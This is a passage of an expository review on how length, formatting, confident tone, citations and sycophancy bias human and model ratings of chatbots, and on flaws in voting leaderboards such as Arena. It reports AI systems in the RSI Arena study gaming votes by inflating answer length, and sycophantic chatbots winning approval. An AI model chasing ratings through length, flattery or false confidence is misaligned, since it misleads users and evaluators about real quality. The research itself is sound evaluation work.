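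By 2023, several teams had trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. To test this approach, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own imitators for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

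Tests with known answers gave very different results. On one set of factual questions, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 20% before it learned to imitate ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, matching ChatGPT's share. When ChatGPT used a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time.

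The crowd workers rated answers to different requests from those in the factual tests, so the study doesn't show how many of the preferred answers were wrong. The imitators had also become better at following instructions, which the original models often failed to do, and raters are right to prefer an answer that does what they asked. Ratings rose when the team started from a larger model, and so did test scores. So the raters were responding to more than style, but they gave little sign of noticing how much knowledge the imitators lacked.

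A model could gain knowledge through imitation when the examples were narrow enough. The same 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% after training on 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written.

Later studies have mostly looked at features of style separately, to see what each does to a rater's verdict.

### Fluency

People tend to rate a text more highly when it is easy to read, whatever its content. Machine translation researchers encountered this problem long before chatbots. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall that translation contests adopted human judges as the most reliable standard, but critics then showed that the judges' rankings were inconsistent. They warn that raters who must give a single overall score put fluency ahead of qualities such as factual accuracy.

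*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of fluency, because its readers compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. The readers favoured the paraphrases for clarity and excitement, but the effects were moderate, and they preferred the human version in a substantial share of cases. They also rated the paraphrases as slightly more authentic, even though the human texts were the originals and the model had not been asked to increase authenticity.

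Clarity is a merit in an explanation, but it misleads raters when it also improves their opinion of unrelated qualities. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) demonstrates how one impression can spread to others. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it. An irrelevant answer can still be accurate, so their low opinion of it probably affected their other judgments.

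*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same confusion working in a chatbot's favour. Evaluators scored several chatbots over three rounds and often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The team also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not have been the only cause.

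### Length

A long answer looks thorough, and it can also contain more information. To separate these effects, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely it was that a model's answer was correct. The model chose its answer before explaining it, so the length of the explanation had no effect on whether the answer was right. Some explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

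The 179 participants in this experiment were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the average participant would have been more confident in the right one about 54% of the time when the answers had long explanations, and 57% when they had no reasons. Someone guessing would get 50%.

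Length also goes with higher ratings when people judge answers to their own requests. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same request, each standard deviation of extra length went with a rating 5.56 points higher. This was the largest association among the 12 features they measured, ahead of relevance to the request, at 3.69 points. However, half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, so the extra length may well have added useful information.

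Voters' preferences also seem to depend on what they asked. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. When voters wanted to look up a single fact, their preference for longer answers was less than half as strong as it was overall.

Some of the apparent effect of length may be an effect of content. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for questions about scientific literature, reports that voters preferred longer answers, though less strongly than on general voting sites. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed votes from 102 researchers on that site. After they accounted for several other differences between the answers, length had no detectable effect, but answers with more content that the other answer lacked won more often.

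### Formatting

Headings, bold type and lists help readers find what they need, but they also make an answer look organised before anyone has read it. Most of the evidence on how formatting affects ratings comes from past votes. In 137,113 votes on the French government's Compar:IA site, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. They allowed for which model wrote the answer and for other kinds of formatting. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, that increase would give the one with more bold about 54%.

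Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared formatting with correctness in votes from Chatbot Arena. They had a language model decide which of two answers showed more of a given trait, then measured how well its choices matched the voters'. Their measure, which they call strength, is

strength = κ × relevance

κ (Cohen's kappa) measures agreement between the voters and the model beyond what chance would produce. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model judged that one answer had more of the trait. A positive strength means answers with more of the trait tended to win.

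| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| More open about its limits or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Correct answers did tend to win, which counts against the critics' strongest claim. A feature's strength in the table depends on how often the two answers differ in it as well as how closely votes follow that difference, so formatting's higher strength doesn't show that voters care more about headings than about truth. For example, if formatting differed in 85% of pairs and had a κ of 0.20, while correctness differed in only a third of pairs and had a κ of 0.33, the strengths would be 0.17 and 0.11, as in the table. Yet these voters would follow correctness more closely when the answers differed in it. The language model may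 also have misjudged which answers were correct, which would make correctness look less important than it was.

Formatting and length predicted more of the votes overall, which may be more relevant to a developer who wants to win votes.

Formatting is a fair sign of quality when it makes an answer easier to use, as numbered steps do in a recipe, but it may also raise people's ratings of qualities it doesn't affect. Chen and colleagues found that people rated answers with more lists and headings than competing answers as more helpful and more creative. The formatting may have made those answers more helpful, but it probably didn't make them more creative.

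### Confident tone

A language model can sound sure of itself whether or not it is right, whereas people who sound sure often do know what they are talking about. Hosking and colleagues tested how a confident tone affects raters by giving models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, as if they were very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. One group of crowd workers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

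The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. They missed more errors in the assertive answers and fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they accept that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

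In a separate experiment in the same study, one group of raters scored the overall quality of 900 answers from one to five, and another group recorded which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. This may be partly because raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and an error that people record unreliably will seem to matter less than it does. The raters who scored quality may also have missed the factual errors, rather than noticed them and not cared.

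A later experiment by Steyvers and colleagues confirms that tone has a strong effect. People were much more confident in an answer when the model wrote "I am sure" than when it wrote "I am not sure". This held for all three models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

Their data also show how tone could become a fair sign of quality. Language models produce internal probabilities for their answers, and these distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" attached to the doubtful answers, participants were better at telling which answers were correct. Paying attention to tone was therefore reasonable, but the models' usual tone was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

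### References

A reference suggests that the writer consulted a source and that the reader could too. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether references have to be genuine to sway readers. They showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccination. Some people saw answers with references and others saw answers without. The researchers also randomly varied whether the references were valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken).

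People trusted the answers with references more, and invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw the same kind of answer without them, but on average this did not make them more suspicious of the invalid references.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a similar result using answers with zero, one or five citations. Even random citations increased trust. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, perhaps because of what they found or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

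Miroyan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the votes they studied. Answers with more citations won more often. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations unrelated to the claim were almost as strongly associated with winning as citations that supported it (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285).

Some raters do pay attention to the quality of citations. *SciArena* reports that its voters clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Hou and colleagues reanalysed the site's votes and found that increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a much smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with doctoral-level training also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. All these raters could open the cited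 sources, but they also knew far more about research than the average visitor to a voting site, so the studies can't separate the effect of access from that of expertise.

### Agreement with the rater

People usually think their own opinions are correct, so an answer that agrees with them usually seems correct too. People also like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute that readers of an online forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

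In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies had also made them more certain that they were in the right, and people who believe they are in the right will naturally think well of advice that agrees. The ratings therefore don't show that people preferred flattery to good advice.

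More flattery does not always bring higher ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when they became openly sycophantic. In most conditions, people even found the most flattering replies less warm.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that ordinary chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was made more sycophantic, one was made less sycophantic, and one was given no added instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no added instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.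 Without this pressure, all four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the ordinary version. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary version.

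The participants were discussing matters of opinion and the researchers measured accuracy separately, so this doesn't mean that people knowingly chose wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have disagreed in an irritating way. A company that relied on such ratings could still easily end up with the less accurate chatbot. Similarly, OpenAI's user trial didn't reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

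Agreement is a good sign when the user is right. It is no evidence of quality if the chatbot would have agreed anyway.

### What people say they value

Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from 1,396 people who had first said how important various qualities were to them in an answer. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of being factual and informative at 88.7 on average, and of being helpful at 89.6. The survey did not ask about length or formatting, but these and a few other features it left out explained at least as much of the variation in how people rated answers as the text measures the researchers had designed to match the stated values.

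People's stated values did not predict how they would respond to the text measures, but the rest of the study suggests that this was not hypocrisy. People who said they valued a quality did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong in that quality. Longer answers also tended to strike people as more factual and informative, so a rater could sincerely reward factual answers while using length to decide which answers were factual.

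The study doesn't show how often that misled raters, because nobody checked whether the answers were true. It used a count of numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for factual content, but a person who cares a great deal about facts could reasonably ignore both.

People's specific complaints were more informative about how they rated answers than their general values were. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight in their ratings. A developer who wants to know whether users like long answers would learn more by asking about length than by asking whether they value helpfulness.

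### Three reasons for preferring a worse answer

Raters sometimes miss errors they could have found by checking, such as invented references, which they can often detect by opening the link. Testers can reduce these misses by putting the sources next to the answer, allowing more time and paying raters for accuracy. Saphra and colleagues also recommend scoring each quality separately and defining it clearly, though they warn that raters still find it hard to keep the qualities apart.

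In other cases, raters look at an answer but can't tell whether it is right. Most participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had no specialist knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

More time may not help such raters. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports almost no relationship between how long people spent judging a claim and whether they judged it correctly. When people had a model's explanation or retrieved text, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Paying for accuracy is not enough either. Wen and colleagues paid judges more for correct verdicts, but the judges still approved many faulty programs. These raters need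 help from someone who knows the subject, a procedure that checks the answer, or a model whose tone reflects how likely it is to be right.

Raters may also want something other than accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, above the one-third that an even split would give. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

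It would be a mistake to retrain these people as raters, because they said honestly whom they wanted to talk to. Anyone who reports such votes should describe them as measures of preference, not as evidence of good advice, and should test the advice separately.

Most existing studies can't distinguish these cases. A tester could do so by following up with raters who chose the answer containing the error. The tester would first give them the sources, offer a reward for accuracy, and ask them to vote again, then explain the error and hold a final vote. Raters who switched on the second vote had probably not checked the first time. Those who switched only on the final vote had been unable to find the error, and those who never switched wanted something other than accuracy from the answer.

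## Whether public voting leaderboards track capability

Voters favor long answers, bold type and a confident tone, but a leaderboard built from their votes could still rank better chatbots higher, because stronger systems may also write fuller and tidier answers. Voters would then get the order roughly right, but partly for the wrong reasons. The best way to check is to compare the rankings with results that don't depend on votes, as two studies from 2026 do.

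### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena runs the best-known voting leaderboard. Visitors can choose two models by name and compare them, but Arena's rankings count only votes in which the models were anonymous. In the site's first year, Chiang and colleagues also used keyword searches to remove conversations that mentioned a model's name or its maker. These precautions make it harder for a model to win votes because of its famous name.

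Each model's Bradley-Terry rating has a margin of error. Its rank is one plus the number of models that are ahead of it after allowing for those margins, so several models can share a rank. The site shows new and leading models more often than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out its rules as of April 2026, the calculation reweights the votes so that this doesn't distort the ratings.

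In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-to-one chats, 10% of which it turns into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each bias, so that the extra wins these biases produce no longer raise a model's rating.

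Few people would object to removing the advantage an answer gets from appearing on the left, because its position doesn't make it better. Arena uses the same technique to adjust for length and formatting, but it is much less clear that those advantages are undeserved.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the adjustment. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Its formula for a vote between models A and B is

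ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The first two terms are the models' strengths, which are their ratings on a different scale (one unit of β equals about 174 rating points). Each z measures how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, headings, bold phrases or lists, and each γ measures how strongly that difference predicts votes. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

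LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers. A 20-token difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) becomes about 0.02. The same difference between answers of 40 and 20 tokens becomes 0.33, which makes sense because a reader would notice it much more. LMSYS then rescales the results so that the coefficients are comparable.

A computer estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together. Since each model has its own strength, the style coefficients depend largely on what happens when a model writes a longer or more heavily formatted answer than it usually does. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, which means that an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28, raising an even chance of winning to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were all between 0.019 and 0.031.

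The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and the top model stayed in first place. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

LMSYS acknowledged that the adjustment could penalise good answers. When a chatbot writes out its reasoning on a hard problem, its answer is longer and more likely to be right, but the formula may attribute the extra wins to length.

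### Bold type and varied vocabulary in the French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues applied a broader version of style control to 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA. Besides length and formatting, they measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They calculated vocabulary variety as the share of different words in every stretch of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to an answer's total length.

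When the formula included formatting, length and language, answers with one standard deviation more bold type had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and answers with one standard deviation more vocabulary variety had 16.8% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, those answers would win about 53% and 54% of the votes, respectively. When the formula included only formatting, the estimate for bold type on the same votes was 20.4%, so nearly half of the apparent effect overlapped with length and language.

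The link with bold type was also much weaker in longer conversations. Bold was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds after several. Visitors may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do. But visitors also choose whether to keep talking, and those who continue may have different questions or read more carefully anyway.

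Small advantages can cause large changes in rank when many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The live Compar:IA site, which used somewhat different data, has its own style control. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

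Many people would find the adjusted order more believable because they expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this expectation comes from elsewhere and doesn't validate the adjustment, so they compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
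|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The first row is the most useful because the index combines many benchmarks and covers the most models. The raw ranking matched the index fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that votes measure only how easily people are swayed. However, the models ranged from very weak to very strong, and a ranking can separate those extremes while getting much of the middle wrong.

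Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that style control makes rankings worse. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The intervals for the other benchmarks also include zero, though FrontierMath's only just does. The seven small drops are not independent evidence, since they come from the same votes and many of the same models.

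The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved a long way on the live site. Neither had a matching entry in the Epoch index, so nobody can say whether the index would have supported those moves. The index placed Gemini 3.1 Pro well above the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the raw live ranking put 3.1 Pro 15th and 2.5 Flash fifth. After style control they were 27th and 12th, so the order still contradicted the index and the gap had grown from 10 places to 15.

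Controlling for formatting slightly improved agreement with Arena's rankings in all four comparisons, but the differences could be due to chance. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the adjusted ranking was closer to the preferences of another set of voters.

These results don't show whether the effect of style on ratings reflects bias, merit or both. Models that formatted more also had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), which could be because good models organise their answers well or because voters simply like formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and propose an experiment in which a site randomly changes an answer's formatting but not its content. Someone would still have to check whether the formatting helped readers understand or use the answer.

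### RSI Arena

Commercial chatbots differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one wins. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models built from the same NVIDIA model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Ten AI systems each spent up to six days turning it into an assistant, choosing their own data and training methods. The researchers then tested the ten models on benchmarks and had people compare them in blind votes, online and at a research conference on language models.

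To combine results from 12 benchmarks, Huang and colleagues calculated how far each model had moved on each benchmark from the starting model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own finished assistant. Matching the assistant counted as 100%. They took the median across the benchmarks as each model's overall progress, and the best model reached 76%.

Benchmark progress and voters' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73. With only ten models, chance could easily produce any correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65, so this one is probably real, but its size is uncertain. At least two of the 12 benchmarks used a model judge, so part of the correlation may reflect agreement between model judges and human voters. As in the French study, correcting for length and formatting changed the ratings without making them match benchmarks better; the correlation was 0.72 after the correction.

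The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of the votes for longer answers were probably sensible. The lowest-rated model gave answers of fewer than 150 characters, about one sentence, 21% of the time. A visitor who had asked for an explanation could reasonably prefer almost anything longer.

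The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, ranked eighth of the ten among voters. It scored 66.7%, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's assistant with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It had learned to write long chains of reasoning, which the voting site hid from visitors. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the length limit, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Visitors might therefore have seen a brief or hurried reply.

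The voters' judgment was reasonable, since only about one question in eight was about mathematics, and a chatbot that thinks for too long and then answers badly isn't much use to the person asking. But a single rating can hide a large difference between abilities, and anyone who followed the votes to choose a chatbot for mathematics would have chosen badly.

The benchmarks had a similar weakness. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a program graded answers by looking for a final line in a fixed format. One model left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, though a person reading those answers might have found many of them correct. Votes and benchmarks can therefore disagree because of flaws in how the benchmark is scored.

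### Training on the votes

Huang and colleagues then gave each AI system the votes involving its own model and up to three more days to improve that model. New voters compared the revised models with NVIDIA's assistant, which had not changed. Eight of the ten models narrowed their style-adjusted gap with the assistant. Benchmark results hardly changed, with a median gain of two percentage points of progress, and their changes had a correlation of −0.19 with changes in ratings.

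The most extreme case was the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gained 172 rating points on NVIDIA's assistant while its benchmark progress rose by only four points. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. One of the AI systems concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged its model to write more. Another used an automatic scorer to choose among versions, although it had found that the scorer predicted votes about as well as length alone did.

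This seems to fit the model of approval training, in which appeal rises faster than quality. But people could also have been rewarding improvements that the benchmarks missed. The AI systems used the feedback to fix answers that stopped too soon, repeated themselves or refused reasonable requests. One system gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The system that ranked first after style control kept its place while writing much shorter answers.

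The correlation of −0.19 comes from only ten models, so the true relationship could be moderately positive or moderately negative. One of the clearest mismatches came from a model that gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because it had stopped ending its answers in the required format. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model has become more capable because its rating has risen. A ranking of different models may track capability fairly well even when changes to one model's rating don't.

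### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, which surprised users who had tried it and thought it was worse than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was different from the one users could get. The company Surge AI says that when someone asked this version the time, it replied with bold text, emoji and a list of options.

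In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit people's preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said it would test the public version. It also changed its rules, so that a company that tests a model before release and wants a score at launch must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

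Voters seem to have liked a chatty manner, which shows judge susceptibility if the manner didn't make the answers more useful. The public was also given a score for a model it couldn't use, which would have been misleading even if voters had judged every answer perfectly.

### Selective submission

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that some companies could also raise their scores by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, before the Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

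Luck gives such a company an advantage even if all its versions are identical. Suppose it enters 27 copies of one model and each receives 1,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents. Random variation in the votes would give the ratings a standard deviation of about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy would be rated about 22 points too high. That error would predict a 53% win rate against a model that is actually its equal.

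Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is well within the margins of error. That defends the site's calculations, but a company that can publish whichever score is higher still benefits from chance variation.

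The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain in its simulation of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived.

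New votes correct for luck. If the best of the 27 copies received 2,000 new votes on top of its original 1,000, its excess would fall from about 22 points to about seven. But if voters really prefer one version of a model, it will keep its advantage however many people vote. Singh and colleagues also entered different versions of a larger Cohere model, and two of them scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

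LMArena said that letting developers test several versions of a model and choose the one with the most votes is how a useful test should work, because it helps them find their best model. That is true to the extent that votes reflect quality. But this method can select for appeal as well as quality, just as choosing the answer a judge rates highest can. Companies that can test more versions can select more strongly for both.

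Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies avoided this point. He added that when companies can keep unsuccessful scores private, the public loses evidence about how well those companies are doing. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once. Under its successor's 2026 rules, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The rules still let companies test several versions and withhold the scores of those they never release.

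Singh and colleagues also raised an objection about access to data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data from the site, including visitors' requests, and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that a model scores Arena-Hard instead of people, so the experiment didn't show that the trained model would win more human votes. The experiment does suggest that a developer with Arena data could prepare a model for the kinds of requests visitors make without making it much better at anything else.

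A company could publish its luckiest score from private testing even if voters made no mistakes. Banning private testing would address that problem, but it would not stop voters from rewarding tidy answers that are wrong.

### Checking individual votes

Surge AI made the harshest criticism of the voters. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that said a round nine-inch cake pan was the same size as a nine-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. In another, they preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Surge blamed people who skim for two seconds and choose whatever looks impressive.

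Surge sells expert rating, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes from the public are worthless. Its examples may still be right, but Surge doesn't explain in its article how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or whether the reviewers knew what the voters had picked. It also gives no evidence for the two-second figure.

If all 500 votes were choices between two answers and Surge was right each time, the 52% disagreement rate would mean that voters did slightly worse than chance. Rankings built from such votes should barely correlate with benchmarks, yet the French ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch index and 0.79 with Arena's own ranking. Surge may have counted ties as disagreements, or its sample may have contained unusually close or difficult cases. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often voters choose the worse answer.

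The early evidence from Arena was much more favourable. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge anonymous answers from 160 past battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% or 90% of the time, depending on the pairing. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters' mistakes, including overlooking factual errors.

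Those figures are less reassuring when we consider how uneven the contests were. GPT-4-Turbo won 76% or 81% of the time with the voters and between 83% and 89% of the time with the students. Two people who both favour the same model that often will agree on most contests even if they never notice the same strengths and weaknesses. Calculated from these win rates, that kind of agreement would come to between 67% and 75%. The real figures ranged from about two points below this baseline to 12 points above it. (The calculation is approximate because it ignores ties.)

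The students' agreement with each other was only four to 11 points above the same kind of baseline, so the problem isn't limited to the voters. The study gives good evidence that the public and more careful judges agreed on which model was better overall. It gives much weaker evidence that they agreed on which answer was better in a given case, especially when two models are close.

Voters can be unreliable on individual answers and still produce a good ranking. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B 70% of the time, and voters choose the worse answer a quarter of the time, at random. A will win 60% of the votes (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). The gap between their ratings shrinks from 147 points to 70, but A remains ahead. If voters make just as many mistakes but every mistake favours B's tidier answers, A wins only 45% of the votes and B takes the lead. Collecting more votes overcomes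 random mistakes, but when the mistakes all favour B, it makes the wrong order look more certain.

Newer evidence on how carefully people vote is mixed. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one of the answers was off-topic, so they were doing at least some reading. But Huang and colleagues rejected 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes, partly because some voters hadn't had time to read both answers. A public site that keeps such votes will have noisier results, and voters in a hurry may be especially likely to judge answers by their appearance.

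Voters' standards can also change without changing the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the same voters became harsher over time. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Better chatbots had apparently raised voters' expectations, but voters still preferred the same models. This consistency would be reassuring if it came from voters recognising better answers, but a lasting preference for longer answers could also produce it.

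## Whether model judges are misled in the same ways

A language model that replaces human voters as the judge may have picked up their habits, because it learned from human writing and its developer has usually trained it on human preferences too. Still, a model doesn't skim to save time, and flattery aimed at the user shouldn't work on a third party that only reads the exchange.

### How a model judge works

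Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe the basic method for using a model as a judge. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. They then give it the user's question and two answers, marked A and B. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie.

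Telling the model to ignore the order of the answers isn't enough. In one example, two chatbots answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose the answer it saw first, on the grounds that it was more detailed and covered more topics. When the researchers swapped the answers, GPT-4 chose the other one and gave almost the same reasons.

The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, switching the order of the answers. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times, and otherwise the result is a tie. This stops a preference for one position from helping either chatbot, though it doesn't improve the judge's judgment.

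### Preference for a position

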